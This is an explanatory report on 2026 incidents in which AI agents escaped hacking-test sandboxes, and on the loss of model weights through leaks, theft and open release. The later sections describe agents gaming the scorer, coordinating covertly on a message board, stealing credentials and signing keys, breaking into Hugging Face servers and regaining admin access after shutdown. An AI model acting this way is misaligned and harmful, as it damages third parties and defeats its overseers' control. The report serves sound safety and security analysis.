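Woodward told Scientific American that OpenAI's system simply did what it was asked. If so, describing it as a system that pursues something is misleading, because it was pursuing OpenAI's own test.

This describes some of the agents better than others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every problem, and that they then worked for days on getting the scorer to accept it, which is still an attempt to pass the test. But OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own problems and were collecting access and credentials for the group, while others read the same messages and declined to take part. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another among the causes of the incident. Nobody had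 assigned those goals, though they may have grown out of the assigned ones.

Defenders of the agency view reply more simply that the harm to third parties doesn't depend on the motive. Hugging Face would have had to rebuild the same machines if a teenager had broken in out of boredom. State of mind can still matter when a court decides who is to blame. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the offence lies in "knowingly" hacking a website.

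The reply answers Woodward, but it doesn't show that an escape is a new kind of event, because the harm done by burglars and ordinary worms doesn't depend on their motives either. The case for a difference has to rest on the agent's ability to adapt and to replace copies of itself that are deleted.

An agent's motives do matter for future incidents. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who worked on the investigation with Greenblatt, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that concentrating only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". Cotra said that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motivations, will try their hardest to find the remaining holes.

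## The view that losing the weights matters more than who took them

An agent that breaks into other companies' servers can do a lot of damage in a week, but its developer can stop it by halting inference. The developer loses that ability once a working copy of the weights is on computers it doesn't control. For this reason, some people care more about whether the weights got out than about whether the system acted by itself. They would put theft by a burglar or a disloyal employee, a model copying itself out, and a company publishing its own weights in the same category.

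The case draws on separate debates about theft and publication. On theft, RAND argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that whoever holds a model's weights can misuse it without restrictions or monitoring, and needs little besides computers to run it. On publication, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open-weight models come with "no undo button", because anyone can download, copy and redistribute the file indefinitely. Both arguments depend on the fact that a copy runs without any help from the developer.

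### What the developer can no longer do

While Larch is hosted, its developer can patch it, monitor its use, refuse service to an account or retire it. Once a thief has a copy, the developer has none of these powers over it.

Publishing the weights has the same effect. The developer can offer a corrected file, and careful users will install it, but the old one keeps working for everyone else. Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which this happened when users fine-tuned a model, which means training it further on their own data. Standard tests often missed the change.

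To regain control, the developer would have to get every copy deleted, since a single surviving file can be copied any number of times. Suppose investigators had a 99% chance of finding and deleting each copy, independently of the others. Their chance of eliminating all n copies would be 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for ten copies, 37% for a hundred and 0.004% for a thousand. The 99% figure is invented, and it is too high for copies on disconnected disks.

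On this calculation, it matters who took the weights. A spy agency that steals Larch has good reason to keep the file to itself, while a public posting could produce thousands of copies within days. The version may also differ. A developer that plans a release can test the model first and train it to refuse dangerous requests, whereas a thief might take an unfinished version with no safety training. The view is therefore easier to defend in a narrower form. The taker's identity affects how many copies exist and what people do with them, but in every case the developer loses the same powers over each copy.

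### How long a copy takes to leave

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters, the individual numbers in the model, multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A byte is eight bits, and network speeds are in bits per second, so

transfer time = 8 × parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ connection speed.

| Model | File size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, two bytes each | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 12 hours |
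| 65 billion parameters, two bytes each | 130 GB | 17 minutes | 29 hours |
| 1 trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9 days |

These are minimum times, which assume the connection carries nothing else. RAND treats the size of the largest models as an advantage for defenders, because an unauthorised transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or prevent. That is reasonable for a trillion-parameter model behind a slow connection, since the developer would have nine days to spot the transfer. It is much less reassuring for a 27-billion-parameter model, which could be transferred over a fast connection in minutes.

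Quantisation can also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, though this usually reduces the model's quality somewhat. At half a byte per parameter, the 65-billion-parameter model takes up 32.5 GB and can be transferred in a little over four minutes at the faster speed.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company wanted to help researchers who lacked the computing power to study large language models. It offered the weights under a noncommercial licence and decided case by case whether to grant access to applicants from academia, government, civil society and industrial research laboratories. Meta said it set these limits partly to prevent misuse.

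The limits lasted about a week. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a member of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the model. A torrent lets people download a file from one another, so a company has no central server to shut down. Vice described the leak as the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had reached the public.

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but that the company still believed its release strategy balanced "responsibility and openness". Meta also sent takedown requests, including one to GitHub over a user's copy, and that user's page went offline. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, warned people not to upload the weights.

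None of this recovered the model. In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about LLaMA's "unrestrained availability". They thought the leak was predictable because Meta had built so few protections into the release, and they asked what the company had done to track the copies.

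By then, people had changed LLaMA a good deal. *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) reproduces a leaked memo in which a Google researcher listed what followed, with dates. On 12 March, a programmer got LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, though too slowly to be practical. Six days later, another used quantisation to run it at a usable speed on a MacBook.

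Others trained LLaMA to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which the original had not been trained to do. On 13 March, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, an instruction-following version, and a programmer named Eric Wang published code for doing that kind of training within hours on a single consumer graphics card. On 19 March, a group from several universities released a chatbot called Vicuna, which had cost $300 to train. Berkeley released Koala, which cost $100, in early April. In more than half of comparisons with ChatGPT, users either preferred Koala or had no preference.

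Wang's code used a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights form large tables of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA leaves the original table W alone and learns two thin tables, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536, or 256 times fewer. People can train these small tables cheaply and share them separately from LLaMA, so a modification can spread as a small file that works with any copy of the original.

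The leak wasn't responsible for everything on the list. Meta had meant LLaMA for universities, among other institutions, so some of these groups may have had permission to use it. But the memo's author thought that much of the work relied on the leaked weights, and that their release had let anyone with a good laptop and a free evening experiment.

Blumenthal and Hawley feared that criminals would use LLaMA for fraud, malware and harassment. They pointed out that it would write a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The actual uses they described were milder, such as automating conversations on Tinder. They also mentioned that Alpaca, a chatbot built on LLaMA, had gone offline soon after its release because it gave incorrect and troubling answers. Withdrawing Alpaca did not affect the existing copies of LLaMA.

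More than two years later, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, though they warned against taking this as proof of safety. The LLaMA leak is therefore good evidence that a company cannot undo a public leak, but much weaker evidence that such a leak does grave harm. A model from early 2023 also couldn't do most of what worries people about models in 2026.

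### The Mistral leak of 2024

Mistral, a French AI company, reacted quite differently when it lost a model. VentureBeat reported that on or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. A link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. People noticed that the model used Mistral's prompt format and scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one test. Some guessed the name stood for "Mistral quantised".

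Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that the model was the company's. An "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a quantised copy of an old model. The copy had a hidden watermark, which can help a company recognise its model but doesn't stop anyone from running it. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but didn't demand the model's removal. The files were still there when VentureBeat published its story, and another user had already produced an unquantised version.

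Mistral had less to protect than Meta. It was already known for publishing its models, and by Mensch's account it had distributed this one "quite openly". It had also made the model by retraining LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, which Meta had released for others to build on. Mensch added that Mistral had made good progress since then, so the leak also served partly as advertising.

Meta responded to its leak with takedown requests and Mistral with a joke, and neither company got its model back. RAND cites news reports of both leaks when it states that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. The Mistral leak also involved someone outside the company's staff. A company that lets customers run a model on their own machines depends on those customers' security as well as its own, and RAND lists this arrangement among the settings in which developers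 need to protect weights.

### Whether stolen weights lose their value

Stolen weights keep their value because nobody can cancel them as they would a password or a payment card. The same is true of a stolen medical history, but weights can also become more useful after they leak. Strangers trained LLaMA to follow instructions within days of its leak.

A thief also gets what the developer paid for at a tiny fraction of the price. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and an estimate of less than $0.005 to produce a thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

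The main counterpoint is that a model becomes outdated as better ones appear. When LLaMA leaked, the public had nothing comparable to download. Open-weight models are now much closer to the best hosted ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January, a gap similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the scores of hosted models. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

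Hosted models still lead. In a 1 September ranking in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models hold the first four places and open ones the next four. The gap is wider in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the closed models had six to seven months earlier. UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

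These figures suggest that if someone had published the best hosted model in early December 2026, and open-weight developers then kept up their pace, downloaders would have had its abilities three or four months early, or perhaps half a year early for hacking. A leak of an unreleased model that was further ahead would give them a longer lead. The advantage of owning powerful hardware fades as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models' performance within a year.

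A model's ageing protects its developer's business better than it protects the public. A competitor who steals Larch gains little once equally good models are free. How much harm Larch can still do depends on the kind of danger. In hacking, an older model should become less effective as defenders use newer ones to find and repair flaws, though this can take a while. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, despite its lag, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

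Other dangers depend on a fixed level of ability. If Larch could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen in 2026, the same file could do so in 2036, even if newer models were far more capable. Better vaccines or tighter controls on materials might reduce that danger.

### RAND's security levels

If developers can't reverse the loss of weights, preventing it becomes much more important. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at leading AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights. These range from password theft to bribery and armed break-ins, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real organisations. RAND then defined five security levels based on which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

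| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, with monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers | Isolated storage and hardware limits on outgoing data |
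| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely separate network |

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. This is partly because a hosted model has to be online to serve customers, and RAND did not think that anyone could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

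The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed a lot about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

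It is hard to tell how well developers protect their weights today. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the laboratories' security level because they do not state it publicly. The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which SL2 already rules out, but expected this to decline. OpenAI moved one research model's weights into restricted storage after the July break-in, but outsiders can learn little from that about its usual protection.

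In a follow-up study of how to protect know-how, RAND wrote that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, because these closely match ordinary good practice. This does not show whether any of those developers could stop a state.

### Copying a model without its weights

RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), also points to a weakness in drawing the line at the weights. It deals with know-how, meaning the techniques and design choices that make AI systems better. This know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. A company can't take that back either. But a rival who learns how Larch works still has to find the data and computing power to train a similar model, whereas someone with Larch's weights can start using them at once.

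A cheaper route is to use Larch's answers. In distillation, someone collects many of a model's answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The second model has different weights and may be much smaller, but it picks up some of the first one's abilities. RAND's 38 routes include both distillation and model extraction, which tries to work out the original weights from the model's responses. The experts were very unsure how feasible such AI-specific methods were.

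Vicuna is an early example of copying a model through its outputs. Its makers started from LLaMA's weights and trained them on conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI lost no file, yet Vicuna was clearly better than earlier versions of LLaMA. In the memo that Patel and Ahmad published, the author mentioned a claim that Vicuna had reached "parity" with Google's chatbot Bard, but considered the evaluation suspect, partly because another AI model had judged it.

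The developer of a hosted model has some control over distillation. It can watch for and cut off accounts that request suspiciously large numbers of answers, and RAND's SL3 includes a limit on how much one set of credentials can use a model. But once the distilled model exists, someone else holds its weights, and the original developer cannot patch or retire it, just as it could not patch or retire a stolen copy. Account limits also would not have stopped Vicuna, because its makers used conversations that ChatGPT users had already posted online.

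## The view that copies outside the developer's control are normal

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up the same control over the model that it would lose if the weights were stolen. Supporters of open weights accept this. They see nothing wrong with a university running a model that its developer can't switch off, because the developer published the model so that others could run it.

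This view gained a lot of public support in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, by 3 August. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, noted that OpenAI signed later and that Anthropic was not among the signatories.

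### What users gain from a copy of their own

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. More people can get open-weight models, and users can modify them more freely and run them on their own machines. The developer can't take them back or see what people do with them. These properties make the theft of a model so serious, but they are also useful to the people who hold the copies.

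A developer's inability to withdraw a model can help researchers. Companies regularly retire their hosted models, and researchers who used one can then no longer repeat their experiments. A published file stays the same for as long as someone keeps it. Some research, such as work on how a model produces its answers, also needs the weights themselves, and some needs a model without safety filters. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a study that simulated how people behave online, including their abusive posts, which most closed models would refuse to write.

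A downloaded model is private because its developer can't monitor how it is used. A hospital can run one on its own servers without sending patient records to anyone. Microsoft and the other signatories add that a business with its own copy isn't locked into one supplier. The business also saves the cost of training a model. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing to train Meta's Llama 2 models, which anyone could download, would have cost about $6 million at 2024 rental prices.

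Another argument is political. The developer of a closed model alone decides, for every user, what the model may do. The signatories worry that a few closed models would become "single points of failure" on which everyone else depends.

Kapoor and colleagues don't think publishing weights is enough to achieve all of this. To find out where a model's biases come from, researchers also need its training data, which developers often don't release. More competition among companies that build on models is unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few firms that make the chips. The signatories concede that published weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that this doesn't justify a ban, which raises the question of how much harm the copies add.

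### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the additional risk of deliberate misuse that open-weight models create, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. A model that repeats Wikipedia's facts about a virus adds very little risk. They applied their six-step test for marginal risk to the use of AI to find security flaws in software.

| Step | Kapoor and colleagues' answer in 2024 |
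|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to search for flaws |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers already have automated search tools, and one good flaw is enough for them |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders can run the same tools first, protect systems in layers and pay outsiders who report flaws |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers automating the search successfully with an open-weight model |
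| 5. Ask how easily defences can adapt | Models help defenders too, and defenders have better access to their own systems |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models don't tip the balance towards attackers |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, however, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk, because users can train an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models run on a phone or laptop.

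The answer for software flaws needs updating. In July 2026, CAISI, the centre at NIST that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out. It was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February, and well behind the strongest American models. Its main advantages for an attacker were freedom from monitoring and a lower price. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long simulated attack at roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

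Its successor, GLM-5.3, came much closer to the best closed models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, but trailed both on a test of turning flaws into attacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model could build complete attacks by itself and had no meaningful safeguards against misuse. They judged that this significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they said defenders could benefit too.

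There is less evidence about actual harm. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, wrote on 6 October that he knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its release (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). "Black October", a rush of announcements of critical flaws in widely used software, followed later that month. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, wrote that this was when the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. But announcing a flaw isn't an attack, and defenders find flaws too. Lambert thought even reports of overstretched emergency teams looked like "the system working".

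So the answer to the fourth step has changed since 2024, at least regarding ability. It is still unclear how much damage GLM-5.3 has added.

How much GLM-5.3 adds also depends on the baseline. It adds a great deal compared with the tools of 2023, but it may add much less compared with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, roughly tied with it on a general index. Compared with a hosted model of similar ability, the difference depends on how well that model's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming they work well.

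### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

A well-known example of the fifth step, on defence, is Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 when hosted models refused to analyse the July break-in. According to Fortune (2026), the company had first tried an unnamed model from a leading American developer.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the order of the attack, list the credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Because the model ran in-house, the attack data and the credentials in it never left the company.

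Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, argued more generally in a blog post that defenders who can't run advanced AI on their own infrastructure are held back "at exactly the moment speed matters most" (quoted in Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Hugging Face was more cautious. It advised other companies to choose and check a model of their own before an emergency, but wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

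That caution seems right. A provider could avoid such refusals by giving known defenders a less restricted version of its model. Anthropic did something similar in April, when it gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. But a company would need approval before the emergency and would still have to send its data to the provider. Hugging Face's experience is good evidence for keeping a capable model in-house. It is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models, since GLM-5.2 was good enough for the task despite being months behind the best closed models.

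The same break-in gave supporters of open weights another argument, because the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never published. Keeping the model's weights private did not protect Hugging Face, although it did make the agents easier to stop.

### Risks that add up

One criticism of the marginal-risk test is that a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose each new open-weight model lets criminals break into 5% more companies than the last. Anyone who reviewed a single release would find a small effect, but after 15 releases the number of break-ins would have more than doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). Two developers with similar models could also each cite the other's model as proof that their own adds no risk.

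Z.ai itself accepts the criticism in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which it wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. Tse, Galeev and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound even when each release looks acceptable. They want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time and consider whether to change the threshold for release. Developers could also keep the baseline fixed, for example at the tools attackers had in 2023, so that it doesn't rise with every release.

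When a model is ahead of all others, there is no record of misuse to examine at the fourth step, because nobody has used anything comparable. By the time there is one, the developer can't withdraw the model. UK AISI regards the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix flaws before attackers get the same abilities without the safeguards. In hacking, that lag was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has since shrunk. Defenders would lose this preparation time entirely if an open-weight model took the lead.

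Kapoor and colleagues did not offer their test as a complete guide to release decisions, noting that it doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

Tse and colleagues propose stricter checks for models closer to the frontier. A model that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit before release, while a model far behind them needs only a simple evaluation. Testers should measure the most dangerous version a skilled team could make from the weights, which gives them some evidence before anyone misuses the model. The developer can also release the model in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 when it gave selected security partners access first and delayed the weights by two weeks.

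It is encouraging that an open-weight developer delayed a release for safety reasons. But two weeks is short compared with the months of lag defenders had before, and Fasano and colleagues still found the published model badly protected. Both companies have a commercial interest here, since Z.ai publishes its models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

Other supporters of open weights reply that defences accumulate too. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that the outcome depends on who adopts new abilities and how fast. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more chips and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Because skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation, Saxe thinks defenders have more to gain, and therefore wants American companies to publish more of their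 models.

These reasons apply to software, which its owners can often repair within days. They don't carry over easily to biology, because nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. In Anthropic's reply to the July letter, Amodei worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas building a defence would take years.

Amodei's reply was otherwise less hostile to open weights than many people expected. He called models without dangerous abilities "a public good", rejected a ban and asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The signatories of the July letter also favour testing, but they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If that means waiting until a model has done harm, the protections can only apply to later models. Regulators who act on test results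 instead may hold back some models that would never have done much damage.

### Where the four views part

Some people combine parts of several views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the marginal-risk test, describe their position on this year's escapes as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Much of the disagreement is about five questions.

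1. What actually gets out? The comparison with an ordinary break-in holds up well if only an agent's actions left the test environment, and much less well if weights left too.

2. Can a copy sustain itself? People who think an escape differs in kind from a leak need copies that can pay for or seize computers and survive attempts to remove them. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. But some agents in Palisade's copying experiment did use a public model.

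3. Can anyone restrict or track copies? Those who care most about the weights assume that a public copy is gone for good. Licences, takedown requests or ways of recognising modified versions would weaken their case if they worked well enough.

4. Where does the law draw the line? A court or regulator may treat a break-in by an agent, a theft of weights and a deliberate release quite differently, even if the same model ends up on the same stranger's computer.

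5. What can containment achieve? Someone who sees escapes as ordinary security failures would seal the test environment and watch it more closely. This does nothing about a model that anyone can download, so supporters of open weights would rather strengthen the systems that an attacker might target.

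## What left and what stayed in the 2026 test escapes

In the main test escapes of 2026, agents acted on other people's computers, took passwords and keys, and left behind files that later agents could use. None of the developers involved has reported losing a model's weights, but OpenAI, whose agents caused the largest incident, has not said in its published accounts that the weights stayed where they were.

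### The signs in May and June

OpenAI's agents had been getting around their limits for weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. Many ran in sandboxes without internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there on 12 May asking other agents to upload the file. By the next day, other agents were finding such notes on Artifactory and leaving their own.

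On 26 May agents used Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the message board activity and the forbidden internet access around that time. The same day, agents in an unrelated research project found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack.

On 26 June, agents in a hacking test gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, staff traced a monitoring alert to the test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI discovered the intrusion only after the crash, then revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. The leaders of that response did not realise that the agents had been coordinating. Hacking tests resumed on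 7 July.

OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some of these signs "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post the same day that they "should have". The stronger wording seems right, because staff had seen agents on the internet in May and found them with administrator access on 5 July, yet the company restarted the tests two days later.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. In each one, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the problems, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board.

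On 8 July agents regained internet access and set up a new board. Two days later one of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed, and shared them with the rest. OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, the machines behind its live service, and gained full control of at least one. They took credentials for its private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging system, and copied some internal data and four private code repositories. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base, but did not breach Modal's own platform.

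Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. The Record reported that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Other people download and run those files, so a corrupted model could have spread the attack much further. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never went into use.

Greenblatt and two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files, posted in about five days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never found the board. Roughly 700 of the agents on the board joined the attack. About 95% of those ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

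OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July disclosure of the incident that the models had been looking for the test's solutions. Greenblatt and METR concluded that most of the agents were more interested in how the scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the right flags, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool the scorer.

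Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% had this as their main motive, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully. Either way, the agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained their flags.

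The agents attacked other companies' machines, but they kept running on OpenAI's. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same time, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Greenblatt and METR suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but do not know what it was. Activity on the board then fell sharply. The agents had installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds but could not generate its own.

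### What earlier agents left for later ones

After being shut out of Hugging Face, agents turned back to OpenAI's own research systems from 13 July. They stole the digital key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials, which let them issue credentials that the service would accept as genuine.

On 19 July, agents in a separate test found key material and code for using it, which earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory. They made themselves a new administrator credential and regained control of the service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these agents ran on another internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's later model Astra. OpenAI points out that the agents could generate new credentials whenever they wanted, so they did not need to keep a hidden program running on Artifactory.

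Greenblatt and METR found other cases of agents taking over earlier agents' work. One agent running low on computing budget passed its notes to a newcomer that was working on the same problem with a much larger budget. The newcomer then organised the work of hundreds of others. After 13 July, a later group of agents rediscovered the message board and adopted a system of signed messages that the first group had invented to prevent impersonation.

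None of this required an agent to copy its weights or keep itself running. The work could continue because the notes were still there and OpenAI kept starting new agents that might read them. A stored key does nothing on its own, like any leaked file, but here the next reader was an agent that could use it immediately. OpenAI therefore had to find and remove what the agents had written down, because stopping every running agent would not have been enough.

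The agents gained their most extensive access to OpenAI's systems after the first alert, which OpenAI's timeline for 19 July puts at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, mostly passwords and keys used by programs, including some for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of a machine outside their container, and they became administrators of its cluster, the group of machines it belonged to. They also opened connections that may have exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to the internet. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the first alert.

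### Tracing the attack and shutting down the model

OpenAI did not yet know that this activity was connected to Hugging Face, which had announced its break-in on 16 July. It learned of the connection on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had been using. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

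OpenAI deleted the agents' accounts and message board, blocked ExploitGym from running, cut the sandboxes off from outside networks and removed Artifactory from that environment. It also began rebuilding the compromised cluster. These are ordinary repairs after an intrusion. Shutting down the model was more unusual and took longer.

By 23 July OpenAI's teams had reported that all work on the research model's family was shut down, and the company had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference connected with the model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family that was still in light use. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights from some point in its training, and a developer may keep many. When OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, it also removed the copies that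 researchers had been using.

After making the connection, OpenAI took nine days to find the last running version it has reported, which was on machines it controlled. A developer can switch off a hosted model only if it knows where every version is running.

### Whether the weights left

Locking down a file protects it from then on, but does not show whether someone has already copied it. OpenAI has not said whether its agents reached or copied the research model's weights. It did not address the question in its July disclosure, the updates it added later that month, the technical report or the accompanying blog post. It did write that the incident had not affected customer data or its products.

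After the disclosure, some people publicly demanded that OpenAI prove that no copy of the model was running on a stranger's computer. They accepted that such a copy was unlikely, but argued that OpenAI should bear the burden of proof and that every developer should provide this kind of evidence after every escape. They pointed out that other safety-critical industries have to demonstrate that their systems are safe.

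The usual reply was that developers keep the weights on separate machines, which they guard more closely, partly by limiting how much data can leave. Breaking into those machines as well would probably have set off more alarms than an attack on an outside company. Some people also thought it unreasonable to demand proof when nothing suggested that a copy had left.

Those who wanted proof did not accept an assumption about OpenAI's security, because the company had also thought its sandboxes were closed and had missed the attack on Hugging Face for days. They also worried that agents might have tampered with the logs and that OpenAI was relying heavily on AI to investigate.

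Theft of the weights looks unlikely from what OpenAI has published. The cluster that agents controlled on 19 July supported the virtual machines where agents run their commands, and OpenAI does not describe any intrusion into the servers that run its models. The file sizes are also some evidence against theft. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives was a 731 MB private dataset that agents took from Hugging Face's storage and copied into OpenAI's systems. A 27-billion-parameter model, at 54 GB, is about 74 times as large. The research model's weights are probably much larger than that, since OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

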